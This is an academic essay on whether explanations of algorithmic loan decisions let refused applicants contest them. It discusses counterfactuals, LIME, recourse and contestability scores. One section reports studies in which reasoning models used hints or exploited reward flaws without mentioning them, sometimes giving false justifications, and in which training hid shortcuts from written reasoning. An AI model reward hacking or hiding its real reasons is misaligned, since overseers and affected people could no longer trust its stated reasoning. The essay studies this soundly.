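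Bordt and colleagues doubt that an independent examiner should spend her time on the explanations. To check them, she must be able to run the model on inputs of her choosing. She could then test directly whether it treats men and women differently, without relying on an account that the lender selected. Access to the code and training data would let her rule out crude manipulation, but it would not identify the correct explanation, because several would still be defensible.

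This argument is convincing for a regulator with staff and access. An applicant usually has neither, and the lender's explanation may be all she gets. Bordt and colleagues also point out that trust in human experts develops over repeated dealings, in which a false explanation eventually damages the expert's reputation. A lender has little reason to worry about its reputation with someone who applies for one loan and never returns.

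### Choosing among true explanations

Counterfactuals avoid some of these problems, because anyone with access to the model can check them. If the lender tells the applicant that she would have got the loan with an income of 1,200 euros and no defaults, running the model on that record will show whether that is true. But the lender may have many counterfactuals to choose from. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 for each individual in the German loan data, using a common type of model.

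Suppose the applicant's credit file lists two defaults, one of which is not hers, and that removing either would also have been enough for approval. If the lender tells her that she would have been approved with one fewer default, she has a reason to check her file. If it tells her instead that she would have been approved with an income of 1,500 euros, she will probably think about her wages. Both statements are completely faithful to the model, but the second makes her less likely to find the error.

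Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2025) call this kind of problem explanation hacking. They focus on recourse, where the institution's advice is supposed to be feasible. This requirement gives the institution a respectable reason for choosing some explanations over others, and its own interests can influence the choice. For example, advice to earn more may be feasible but still direct attention away from a questionable rule. They recommend that explanations aim instead to help people understand the decision.

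The search program can make the selection through its measure of distance, without anybody intending to mislead. A lender that counts a change of address as a large step will seldom tell applicants that their postcode mattered. The model also determines which statements are available. For a typical applicant in the German data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another that had reached the same decision. On the breast cancer data, a linear regression had many counterfactuals that changed a single feature, while a random forest with a similarly low error rate had none. (Models of equal accuracy can also reach different decisions about the same person, which raises a separate question about whether the decision itself should stand.)

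Offering several counterfactuals, as Wachter and colleagues recommend, only reduces the problem, because the lender still chooses which ones to give. Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of their own. The applicant could then ask about the defaults, even if the lender had emphasised something else.

### Language models that state their reasoning

A lender could also ask a large language model to decide on an application and give reasons. Some of these models, called reasoning models, write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This text looks more promising than a LIME formula because the model draws on it in producing the answer, whereas a separate program fits a LIME formula to the output afterwards. However, the answer can also depend on things the text leaves out.

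Researchers can test a model's explanations by planting an influence on its answer and checking whether the model mentions it. The experiment in Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) used multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the suggested answer, which was good evidence that the hint had affected it, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. The chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

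Anthropic also trained models on tasks with a planted flaw that rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the tasks they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. Some instead wrote a false argument for the wrong answer. In a loan decision, the equivalent would be a model that relied on an applicant's name or neighbourhood but gave a plausible explanation about her debts.

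These models date from early 2025 and were tested on exam questions rather than decisions about people, so the percentages may not apply to a lender's model today. More recent evidence shows that training can make written reasoning less faithful. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways of getting a high grade without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A model can then improve its grade either by giving up the shortcut or by leaving it out of the text.

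Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that its reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was taking fewer shortcuts when it was taking more.

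Google compared this with a similar run in which the grading process could no longer see the reasoning. The mentions stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. It was a small run and not part of any model that Google released, so it shows that the effect can happen, but not how common it is. Dragan and Popa give it as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. An employer or lender would face the same danger if it trained a model until its written reasons contained nothing objectionable. The training might remove the objectionable reasons from the text while they still influenced the decisions.

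Models also differ in how much they can control their chains of thought, for example by following instructions about what to write there. According to Cheng, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this control than any other current model, but nobody knew this when it came out because there was not yet a test for it. Greater control makes the chain of thought weaker evidence of what produced the answer, though it does not prove that a model conceals anything.

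There may also be less written reasoning to examine in future. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers think OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote a 2025 paper asking developers to report such changes.

### Readable models and imperfect clues

One answer to these problems is to use a readable model, such as a short formula, which needs no approximation. Bordt and colleagues expect that large parts of their criticism would not apply to such models, but they know of no research that has tested them in settings where the explainer and the recipient have opposing interests.

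A lender with a readable formula could still choose the least awkward counterfactual for its letter, since even the linear regression in the breast cancer example had plenty that changed only one feature. An applicant who has the formula can work out the others herself, but she gets little of this benefit if the lender keeps it secret. The formula must also be the one the lender uses. Some programs extract readable rules from an opaque model after training, and those rules are another approximation.

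Post-hoc explanations can also be useful without being fully faithful. Longo and colleagues describe an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright watermark that often appeared in the horse pictures. Explanations that highlight the relevant parts of an image can quickly expose this kind of mistake. Researchers can even use conflicts between explanations to find wrongly labelled items in a large database. But explanations still need careful interpretation. If a program highlights the teeth in a photograph of someone a model has classified as a young adult, the model may be responding to white teeth or to a smile.

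If an explanation suggests that a classifier relies on a watermark to recognise a horse, the developer does not have to trust it. She can delete the watermark and see whether the classifier still recognises the horse. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* treats explanations as signals to use alongside other checks. Huang and Grote mention a similar view, that explanations work best as a sanity check, though some of its supporters think that cleaning the data or detecting unusual cases prevents errors more efficiently.

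The applicant can sometimes do the same. If an unreliable explanation leads her to check her defaults and she finds that one belongs to a stranger, the credit file proves the mistake, and the quality of the explanation no longer matters. She is much worse off when the explanation leaves out the defaults, because nothing then points her to the mistake. She also cannot assume that the defaults did not count, since the method may have missed them or the lender may have picked another reason.

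## What contestability is, and why an explanation does not provide it

For a refused loan applicant, "recourse" can mean two different things. In ordinary and legal usage, it is a way of putting a wrong right, for instance by reversing a decision or paying compensation. In computer science, it usually means advice about what to change before applying again. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) point out this difference in *Conceptualising Contestability*, a study of responses to an Australian government paper on AI ethics. The government paper used "recourse mechanisms" to mean avenues for appeal. It is clearer to call the repair of a wrong decision a remedy, and the advice algorithmic recourse.

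### Advice for the next application

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define recourse as a person's ability to get the outcome she wants from a fixed model by altering inputs that she can change. For an applicant with the record *x*, their program looks for the set of changes *a* that solves

$$\min_a \ \text{cost}(a; x) \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x + a) = +1 \ \text{ and } \ a \in A(x)$$

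Here *f(x + a)* = +1 means the model approves the altered record, and *A(x)* contains only changes this person could make, such as closing a credit card or earning more. It excludes changes such as becoming younger or holding a fractional number of cards.

Ustun and colleagues call the resulting list of options a flipset. Their invented example gives someone refused credit three options, any one of which would be enough to reverse the decision: reduce the number of credit cards from five to three, reduce current debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or open both a savings account and a retirement account.

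Sometimes the program finds no solution, which proves that the model offers this person no recourse. This can happen when a model relies on age or uses a stricter threshold. A model can also offer recourse that is unrealistic, such as requiring someone who earns $50,000 to earn $1 million. Both problems can occur even when the model is a short formula that anyone can read, so a transparent model does not guarantee recourse. Ustun and colleagues also state that the actions in a flipset do not represent the main reasons for the model's prediction.

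Later research has tried to make the advice more realistic. Huang and Grote describe work by Karimi and colleagues, who noticed that a list of required values does not tell applicants how to reach them. Features also affect each other. An applicant who gets a better-paid job will probably save more too, so advice that treats income and savings as separate tasks may include more than she needs to do. Karimi and colleagues therefore model the causal links between features and look for the least demanding action that would lead to approval.

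Good advice of this kind is valuable to people who have to plan their lives around such systems. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano argue in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse* that recourse supports both trust and the ability to pursue goals over time. They use "recourse" broadly, to mean a systematic process of reversing unfavourable decisions. *From Explanation to Recommendation* (Sullivan and Verreault-Julien, 2022) treats recourse as a problem of recommendation rather than explanation, and argues that good recommendations should give people real options.

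Most research on algorithmic recourse takes the refusal itself for granted. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) gives the example of Mario, a homeowner who is refused a bank loan for renovations. Mario might ask which factors led to the rejection and how he could improve his chances in future. He might also ask whether the bank was right to reject him, but recourse does not address that question. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, adds that recourse takes the goal as fixed, whether it is credit, a job or a university place, and does not consider how the person came to want it.

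### Changing her circumstances or changing the decision

Huang and Grote contrast recourse with contestability on several points, and Freiesleben and colleagues draw much the same contrast.

| | Algorithmic recourse | Contestation |
|---|---|---|
| Decision at stake | A future one | One already made |
| Starting assumption | The refusal was correct | The refusal may be wrong |
| What has to change | The applicant's circumstances | The lender's decision |
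| Relationship with the lender | Cooperative | Adversarial |
| Most useful features | Those she can change | Often those the lender should not use |

Recourse and contestation differ most in what they assume about the applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues see recourse as meant for an applicant who really would have defaulted, so good advice should make her able to repay as well as get her approved. An applicant who contests the refusal maintains that she would have repaid all along, so the lender should correct its decision and she doesn't need to change anything.

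Cooperation between the lender and the applicant is also an assumption, because the lender may have its own reasons for steering her. Once she contests the decision, their interests openly conflict.

Huang and Grote use the example of Kenji, a rejected job applicant, to illustrate how the useful features differ. The employer's model would have selected him if he had one more year of experience, or if he were white. Kenji can use the statement about experience to plan his next application. He cannot change his race, but the statement about race is much better evidence that the employer treated him wrongly. Huang and Grote conclude that a single counterfactual cannot be expected to serve both purposes.

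This conclusion holds better for discrimination than for mistakes in the data. Huang and Grote also describe Aisha, whom a bank refuses a mortgage because her debts are too high relative to her income. Suppose the bank tells her the ratio that would have got her approved. If the bank's record is accurate, she has a target to work towards. If her true ratio is already below that level, she can tell from the same explanation that the record is wrong. She needs to know her own finances and to have somebody at the bank who will correct the file, but she does not need a second explanation.

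### Narrow and broad definitions

Huang and Grote call a decision contestable when the person concerned receives information good enough to support a demand for its reversal. The definition applies to a single unfavourable decision about one person, who may have experts to help her. The information can be of any kind, including a statement of how uncertain the model was, which is not an explanation. It must indicate a serious possibility of error, enough to start a review but not necessarily to reverse the decision.

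This definition lets us ask precisely what an applicant needs to know. Its weakness is that it defines contestability only by the information she has. A lender could give her conclusive proof of its mistake and have no procedure for acting on it. Huang and Grote acknowledge that she also depends on background conditions such as legal protections, but they leave these out of the definition.

Ploug and Holm (2020), in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, also start from information, but they give patients more to contest. A patient should be able to challenge the use of her personal data, possible bias, the system's performance, and the division of work between the system and the doctors. From these four dimensions they derive thirteen items of information, including where the data came from, who labelled the training examples, which other diagnoses were possible and how probable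 they were, what would lead to a reconsideration, and who is legally responsible. Doctors would always have to tell patients that an AI system had given advice, but patients would not receive all thirteen items automatically.

Ploug and Holm call a bare right to contest "empty", because being allowed to disagree does not help a patient who lacks the means to argue. The thirteen items have the reverse problem, since they all give the patient information but none gives the power to get the diagnosis changed. An informed patient can often ask another doctor or decline the treatment. A loan applicant has no comparable way to escape a refusal, so the same information would help her less.

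*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) takes a much broader view. It describes contestable systems as open and responsive to human intervention throughout their lifecycle, including during design. Drawing on a review of earlier research, it sets out five features that systems should have and six practices for their developers. Explanations are one of the features, alongside safeguards, interactive control, requests for human review, and tools for outside scrutiny. One proposed safeguard is a second automated system, run by another organisation, which checks each decision and passes disagreements to a person. The practices range from assessing possible harms before development to monitoring the system once it is in use.

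On this account, contesting a decision requires an exchange of arguments about the particular case. The reviewer must be able to consider information the system did not supply and to change the decision. Alfrink and colleagues also want people to be able to act together, because an appeals procedure that takes one case at a time can overlook a harm that many people share.

A broad definition of contestability has a drawback, because an institution could consult the public, commission audits and publish its documentation, yet still refuse to hear an applicant whose file wrongly lists another person's default. Huang and Grote prefer to keep the defence of a whole system separate from a challenge to one decision, because the two require different information.

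People outside research also disagree about the scope. Lyons and colleagues analysed 65 submissions that mentioned contestability or related terms in response to the Australian paper, which proposed that people should be able to challenge "the use or output of the algorithm". The submitters disagreed about what contestability is, but they agreed that it should protect individuals and expected it to need the same processes as challenges to human decisions. Most were companies and academics, so the submissions are weak evidence of what people subject to algorithmic decisions want.

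Lyons and colleagues hold that contestability requires avenues for a challenge and processes for reviewing it, in addition to an explanation. It follows that a decision process is contestable if people can challenge a decision and have it corrected if the challenge succeeds. This definition fits the refused applicant's situation. It includes the information that Huang and Grote describe but also covers what happens after the applicant presents it. Public participation in design may make a system better, but it does not make an individual decision contestable under this definition.

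### Formulas and a score

Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, try to make contestability measurable. They define it as a property of AI systems that lets affected people challenge, scrutinise and influence either present outcomes or future decision-making, and they express it in two conditions. The first, in simplified notation, concerns explanations:

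$$\forall s\ \forall d\ \exists c \in C_s:\ E(d) \rightarrow c$$

For every affected person *s* and every decision *d*, the explanation *E(d)* must lead to some action *c* that the person is capable of taking. The set *C<sub>s</sub>* contains the actions open to that person for challenging or influencing the system. The second condition concerns the system *A* as a whole. Without its symbols for the explanation, it is:

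$$\forall s\ \exists x\ \exists c:\ \phi(c, A(x), A)$$

Here *A(x)* is the system's decision on input *x*, *c* is again a challenge, and φ stands for success, meaning either a corrected decision or a change to the system, such as a model update or an audit.

The condition for the whole system is easy to meet, because it requires only that for each person there is some input *x* on which a challenge would succeed. Suppose a lender reverses any refusal that resulted from a wrong date of birth and rejects every other challenge. Every applicant would win in one imaginable case, so the lender meets the condition, but the woman with a stranger's default on her file still loses. The formula also does not require *x* to be a record about her, and a challenge can count as successful if it triggers an audit while her refusal stands. A stricter condition would require that, for every decision a person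 can show to be wrong, an available challenge corrects that decision.

Moreira and colleagues combine the two conditions with a measure of how often challenges succeed:

$$\alpha K_1 + \beta K_2 + \gamma \min_s \text{SR}(s)$$

*K*<sub>1</sub> is 1 if the condition on explanations holds and 0 if it does not, and *K*<sub>2</sub> is defined the same way for the condition on the system. The Greek letters are weights. *SR* is the success rate for each kind of affected person, and the formula takes the minimum, so the worst-served group determines this part of the result. This is a sensible precaution against a system in which only people with lawyers win. But if the three weights are equal and both conditions hold, a system in which one group never wins still gets two thirds of the maximum. Success rates are also hard to interpret, since a low one may mean that the lender ignores good challenges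 or that it makes few mistakes.

For practical use, Moreira and colleagues propose the Contestability Assessment Score (CAS), which runs from 0 for no contestability to 1 for the maximum. An organisation answers a questionnaire about eight properties. It divides its points for each property by the maximum possible and adds the results according to fixed weights:

$$\text{CAS} = \sum_{p=1}^{8} \lambda_p \, \frac{s_p}{s_p^{\max}}$$

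One of their examples is a bank that uses an opaque model for personal loans. The bank gives generic explanations from LIME, accepts appeals online but only in English, and often takes more than 30 days to answer. The table compares this bank with an imaginary lender that has a readable model, excellent explanations, full records and independent audits, but hears no challenges and never corrects a decision.

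| Property | Weight | Bank that hears appeals | Lender that hears none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 0.30 | 0.150 | 0.300 |
| Openness to contestation | 0.12 | 0.060 | 0 |
| Traceability | 0.12 | 0.084 | 0.120 |
| Built-in safeguards | 0.12 | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| Adaptivity | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Auditing | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| Ease of contestation | 0.07 | 0.021 | 0 |
| Explanation quality | 0.07 | 0.028 | 0.070 |
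| Total | 1.00 | 0.513 | 0.710 |

The lender that nobody can challenge gets the higher score. If it also retrained its model regularly in response to errors, it would reach 0.81. The two explanation properties together carry a weight of 0.37, while openness and ease of contestation carry 0.19. The ability to correct an individual decision appears only under adaptivity, where it adds 0.05.

The worked example also contains errors. Moreira and colleagues give the bank's total as 0.44, but their entries add up to 0.513. They give totals of 0.62 and 0.85 for two improved versions, but those entries add up to 0.801 and 0.960. The bank also receives full marks for safeguards, although it offers no guarantee against retaliation.

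The main problem, which correcting the arithmetic would not solve, is that a weighted sum lets excellent explanations make up for the absence of an appeal. Moreira and colleagues recognise that some properties depend on others and give the more basic ones larger weights, but a larger weight does not make a property indispensable. It would be better to require an open channel and the power to correct decisions before calculating any score. The questionnaire is more useful as a checklist, because it covers practical matters such as deadlines, fees, languages and what to do if a first challenge fails.

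### What a remedy requires

The claim that an explanation alone gives a wrongly treated person no remedy rests on a short argument:

1. A person can get a wrong decision reversed on her own initiative only if she has a ground for saying that it is wrong, a channel for raising it, and someone who is able and obliged to change the result if the ground holds.
2. An explanation supplies at most part of the ground.
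3. So an explanation alone does not enable her to get a wrong decision reversed.

The words "on her own initiative" matter because a lender might find and correct a mistake during an internal check. The applicant would then get her loan without doing anything, but she could not have relied on that happening.

A ground usually combines a fact about the decision with evidence or a standard that shows the decision is wrong. If the lender explains that two defaults counted against the applicant, she still needs the credit file to prove that one belongs to someone else. If it explains that her postcode counted, she needs a reason why it should not have. Some explanations supply almost the whole ground. Kenji's counterfactual about race may need only a well-known law to complete it, but he still needs somewhere to take it and someone who has to act on it.

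People can also contest a decision through unofficial channels. In 2020, British students protested against the algorithm used to set their A-level grades and got it withdrawn through political pressure, without relying on a formal duty to reconsider. A single applicant, however, usually has to rely on an existing procedure.

A court case from Idaho shows that some elements of contestability can exist without others. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) includes it among 43 real disputes over AI systems. The state had a formula for setting budgets under Medicaid, a public health insurance programme, and claimed that it was a trade secret. Because the plaintiffs could not examine the formula's logic, they argued that the state had denied them any meaningful opportunity to contest cuts. They obtained a court-ordered replacement in 2017. But the state had still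 not fully carried out the change when Pi and colleagues wrote, fourteen years into the dispute, which illustrates how little an obligation to correct a decision achieves if nobody enforces it.

The case also counts against Moreira and colleagues' stronger claim that contestation becomes arbitrary without explainability. Explanations are often the only way to find out what to challenge. For mistakes in the data, however, Huang and Grote recommend asking applicants to confirm the bank's records, which takes less work than generating counterfactuals and finds the error more reliably.

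*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes a similar practical test: whether an affected person can see how to challenge a decision, get a prompt and impartial reconsideration, and receive an explanation and remedy in publicly declared terms. Promptness and impartiality are useful additions, because a reviewer with the power to reverse a refusal may not use it if doing so means losing a bonus, and an applicant can't buy the house if the reversal comes after it has been sold to someone else.

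### Six steps from a refusal to a result

Diakopoulos (2026), in *Arguing with AI*, divides an idealised contestation into six steps, which show where an explanation fits. Applied to a loan, they run as follows:

1. The applicant learns of the refusal and the harm it does her.
2. She asks for an explanation and hears that her debt-to-income ratio is above the lender's limit.
3. She considers whether a challenge is worthwhile, using the explanation and anything else she can find, such as audits or documentation.
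4. She presents an argument for changing the decision.
5. The system answers with a justification, for instance that the limit is part of a responsible lending policy.
6. Somebody judges the arguments, and either the decision stands or something changes.

She might challenge the explanation by showing that the lender recorded her ratio wrongly, or accept the figure and challenge the justification by arguing that a fair lending rule should override the lender's policy. In either case, the explanation belongs to the second step, and a lender can provide a flawless one without taking part in the remaining four.

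The process can also fail before anyone asks for anything, since a job applicant who never hears back may not know that a model rejected her. Diakopoulos regards power as the key to the whole process, because the ideal version assumes that the applicant can compel the institution to answer. In practice, institutions may deny responsibility, withhold information or delay. Someone must also have the authority to settle the dispute, and Diakopoulos would not give that role to an AI system.

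### Three imitations of a remedy

Suppose the applicant appeals, and the lender runs the same model on the same record. The score is 0.8 again and the refusal stands. She was able to appeal, but nothing she said could affect the result. Huang and Grote include a rerun among the actions that a decision subject might demand, but in their example of Aisha, the bank corrects her record before rerunning the model, which suggests that a rerun on an unchanged record is not enough. Alfrink and colleagues rule out such a rerun by requiring that reviewers can use more information than the system gave them. If the lender used a language model whose answers vary, the applicant might be approved on a second run, but by chance rather than because of her argument.

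Suppose the lender's website lets anyone click "I disagree with this decision", but nobody reads the messages. Every applicant can click the button, so it could satisfy Moreira and colleagues' condition for explanations. It would also earn points for openness, and more for being free and easy to find. Their longer list of criteria says that a challenge must be able to change the outcome, but the score gives this requirement little weight. Real appeals can be similar. Lyons and colleagues cite a survey of 519 social media users by Myers West, in which many of the 230 who had appealed against content moderation reported problems such as missing instructions or no reply.

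The lender might improve the button by using the messages to retrain its model. This change could benefit future applicants and would count as a success under φ, but the woman who clicked would still have no loan.

The last imitation of contestability is a flipset based on a false record. Suppose a lender's file on an applicant shows $3,250 of debt, but $2,250 of it belongs to a stranger with the same name. Ustun and colleagues' program could advise her to reduce her debt to $1,000. This advice is faithful to the model, and she may be able to follow it. If she pays off the stranger's debt, the model will approve her.

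Under the definition of algorithmic recourse, nothing has gone wrong, because the program treats the recorded *x* as the truth about her. Her real debt is already $1,000, so she doesn't need to change anything. The flipset may still give her a reason to check the file if she recognises that $3,250 cannot be right. According to Lyons and colleagues, Venkatasubramanian and Alfano accept that faulty data call for an appeal rather than a change by the applicant. For that appeal to succeed, she needs proof of what she owes and a lender that will correct the file and decide again. Otherwise she can get the loan only by paying off $2,250 that somebody else borrowed.

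## What an accurate explanation can prove about a decision

Suppose the lender's explanation is completely faithful, and the lender did not choose it to discourage a challenge. The refused applicant has learned something true about the model, but to get the refusal reversed, she has to show that the lender should have approved her. That also requires some belief about what a good decision would look like.

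Selbst and Barocas (2018) argue in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* that people usually get this belief from intuition. One of their examples is a study by Caruana and colleagues of a model that predicted complications from pneumonia. The model had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die, and doctors could see that this was a bad guide to treatment. The pattern in the records was real, because asthma patients watched their breathing, went to hospital sooner and got more attention there. A hospital that treated them as low-risk might have withheld the care that kept them alive.

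The doctors could spot this problem because they already knew how asthma affects breathing. Selbst and Barocas ask what the doctors would have made of a model that relied on skin cancer instead. A pattern linking skin cancer to pneumonia could be real even if nobody has an obvious explanation for it. Machine learning is valuable partly because it finds patterns that people would not have guessed.

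People can also intuitively accept a false pattern when it comes with a good story. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that a classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Selbst and Barocas admit that, while writing about this example, they disagreed about which animal had been in the snow. They suspect the story would have been just as convincing the other way round.

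### What makes a decision wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues examine how much an explanation can prove if the intuition behind the challenge is correct. They judge a decision by the lender's own aims and distinguish three decisions about the same person. Here, the score is the probability that she will repay, and the lender approves anyone whose score is above the threshold τ.

$$d^*(i) = y^{(i)} \qquad\quad d(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p(x) > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\quad \hat d(\tilde x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat p(\tilde x) > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

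The normatively correct decision, *d\**, approves the applicant if she would repay (*y* = 1). The epistemically correct decision, *d*, approves her if *p(x)*, the true probability that people with her true features *x* repay, is high enough. The actual decision, *d̂*, uses the model's estimate of that probability and the features in the lender's file, which may contain mistakes.

Suppose 100 refused applicants each have a true repayment probability of 0.3, below the lender's threshold of 0.5. All the refusals are epistemically correct, but about 30 of the applicants would have repaid, so those refusals are normatively incorrect. Conversely, if a faulty model refuses a woman whose true probability is 0.8, the refusal is epistemically incorrect even if she would have lost her job and defaulted.

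"Normatively correct" here means correct by the decision-maker's own standards, not morally right. A lender with an unfair aim or threshold could still make normatively correct decisions.

Freiesleben and colleagues then rank what a person might be able to show, with the strongest ground at the top.

| Level | What the applicant can show |
|---|---|
| Normative contestability | She would have repaid |
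| Epistemic contestability | Her true features make her likely enough to repay, and the lender refused her |
| Somewhere contestability | The model makes a wrong decision on some record close to hers |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is wrong for some record close to hers |

A record is close if its distance from hers is less than a chosen number ε. Her own record is therefore close, so if the lender has recorded her features correctly, a decision that is epistemically wrong for her is also a wrong decision for at least one close record. A wrong decision in turn requires a wrong estimate. However, a wrong decision for a close record need not be epistemically wrong for her, and a wrong estimate need not lead to a wrong decision. For example, an estimate of 0.6 is inaccurate if the true value is 0.7, but both lead to approval at a threshold of 0.5.

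Only the top two levels give her a reason to have the decision in her own case reversed. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that counterfactuals, LIME and anchors reach only the bottom two.

### Similar people, different decisions

One common intuition is the continuity rule, that people with very similar features should get the same decision. A counterfactual can conflict with it, since it describes a record *x<sub>c</sub>* close to the applicant's that gets the opposite result. Theorem 1 says that if the rule holds for this pair and the distance between them is less than ε, the model makes a wrong decision somewhere nearby:

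$$d(x) = d(x_c) \ \text{ and } \ \hat d(x) \neq \hat d(x_c) \quad \Rightarrow \quad \hat d(x) \neq d(x) \ \text{ or } \ \hat d(x_c) \neq d(x_c)$$

The model gives different answers for two records that should get the same one, so at least one answer is wrong. This doesn't prove that the applicant's own answer is wrong, because the mistake may be in the answer for the other record.

Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on the German loan data and looked for the refused applicant with the closest counterfactual. The tree had refused a request for 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. Both answers are hard to accept as right. The researchers had deliberately let the tree overfit by not limiting its growth, and it classified only 68% of new cases correctly, whereas approving everyone would have been correct about 70% of the time. The example shows how absurd a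 true counterfactual can be, but it is little evidence of how often a working lender's model behaves this way.

Their proofs use a simpler, invented case. A single feature *x*, which one can imagine as income on a scale from 0 to 1, equals the true probability of repaying. Applicants are spread evenly along the scale and the threshold is 0.5. The lender's model is correct at only a few points:

$$p(x) = x \qquad\qquad \hat p(x) = \begin{cases} 2x & \text{if } x < 0.5 \\ 2 - 2x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

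The lender should approve everyone above 0.5 on the scale. But the model's estimate rises to 1 in the middle and then falls back to 0, so the lender approves people between 0.25 and 0.75 and refuses the rest. Suppose Ana is at 0.2 and Beth is at 0.8, so the lender refuses both.

| | Ana | Ana's counterfactual | Beth | Beth's counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, *x* | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
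| Model's estimate | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Lender's decision | Refuse | Approve | Refuse | Approve |
| True probability | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Correct decision | Refuse | Refuse | Approve | Approve |

Both women score 0.4, and each is 0.06 away from a record that the model approves. The continuity rule holds for both pairs. The lender is right to refuse Ana, and the mistake in her case is approving people at 0.26. In Beth's case, the mistake is refusing her. If the lender told each woman only that a change of 0.06 in her income would have got her the loan, the two letters would be identical.

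In this example, a refusal is no more likely to be wrong when there is a close counterfactual. Half of all refusals are wrong, and so are half of the refusals where an approved record is less than 0.1 away.

An applicant will also find it hard to show that the continuity rule applies to her. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of two people who are alike except that one is 17 and the other is 18, and only the 18-year-old can legally take out a loan. Any lender with a threshold must treat some nearly identical people differently. In the invented case, it should refuse someone at 0.49 and approve someone at 0.51. To use the rule, an applicant has to know that the correct cutoff does not fall between her record and the counterfactual, which is close to already knowing what the lender should have decided.

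### What the direction adds

A real counterfactual would normally include a direction. Ana would have got the loan with slightly more income, which is what anyone would expect near a threshold. Beth would have got it with slightly less, which conflicts with another common intuition, the monotonicity rule. According to this rule, if two people differ only in a feature that favours repayment, the one with more of it is at least as likely to repay. So if the lender is right to approve people at 0.74, it is wrong to refuse Beth:

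$$p(0.80) \geq p(0.74) > 0.5$$

The monotonicity rule establishes the first inequality, but the counterfactual does not establish the second. Suppose the true probability of repaying were 0.4*x* instead of *x*. It would still rise with income, but it would be only 0.32 for Beth and about 0.30 for someone at 0.74. The model and its counterfactuals would be unchanged. The lender would then be right to refuse Beth and wrong to approve the people just below her.

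Beth's argument is a form of a fortiori reasoning, which courts use when they apply precedents. *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2024) states the rule that a new case at least as strong as a decided one in every relevant respect must have the same outcome. It also notes that violations come in pairs. If Beth's refusal conflicts with an earlier approval at 0.74, that approval also conflicts with her refusal, and the rule does not determine which decision to change. Someone at 0.77 could claim approval because the weaker applicant was approved, but would face refusal because Beth was refused. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) describes the same deadlock in a small set of legal cases.

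Beth has a stronger case if the lender has actually approved people at 0.74 and stands by those approvals, because she can then demand the same treatment without proving anything about repayment. To refuse her consistently, the lender would have to concede that it should not have approved them or show that more income does not always help. The lender might be able to show this, because very high incomes sometimes come from volatile self-employment.

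We can reasonably expect this consistency from a lender's decisions, but not from people's behaviour. Van Woerkom and colleagues tested the rule on 5,873 records from the COMPAS data, using whether each person actually reoffended as the outcome. Only 8% of the records were consistent with the others. For example, a 49-year-old woman with no earlier offences reoffended, while a 23-year-old man with eleven did not. But when the researchers reduced the data to age and earlier offences and replaced the outcomes with those given by a sensible risk rule, every record was consistent. Beth therefore could not prove much by finding one borrower at 0.74 who repaid, but she could fairly ask the lender to apply its own rule consistently.

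### Slopes that point the wrong way

LIME gives a direction for each feature in its formula. For Beth, it would show that the model's estimate falls as income rises. Theorem 2 sets out when a slope like this proves that the model has made an error. Let *g* be LIME's linear formula, *w<sub>k</sub>* its weight for feature *k*, and π a random record from the applicant's neighbourhood, with each feature varying independently. Suppose the feature ought to count in her favour but *w<sub>k</sub>* is negative. The model's estimate is then wrong for some nearby record if

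$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(g(\pi) - \hat p(\pi))^2\bigr] < \mathrm{Var}(w_k \pi_k)$$

The left side is LIME's average squared error in imitating the model. The right side measures how much the formula's result varies because of this one feature. If the model were accurate everywhere nearby, its estimate would never fall as the feature rose. A function that never falls fits a falling line no better than the best flat line does, and that flat line's error equals the right side. If LIME's error is smaller than that, the model must be inaccurate somewhere nearby.

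An accurate explanation can prove that a model's estimate is wrong, but a wrong estimate can still lead to the right decision. Suppose that among applicants similar to a woman who was refused a loan, the true probability of repaying rises with income from 0.1 to 0.3, while the model's estimate falls from 0.3 to 0.1. LIME would correctly report that extra income counts against her. This is a fault in the model, but both probabilities are well below 0.5 for all these applicants, so the lender is right to refuse them.

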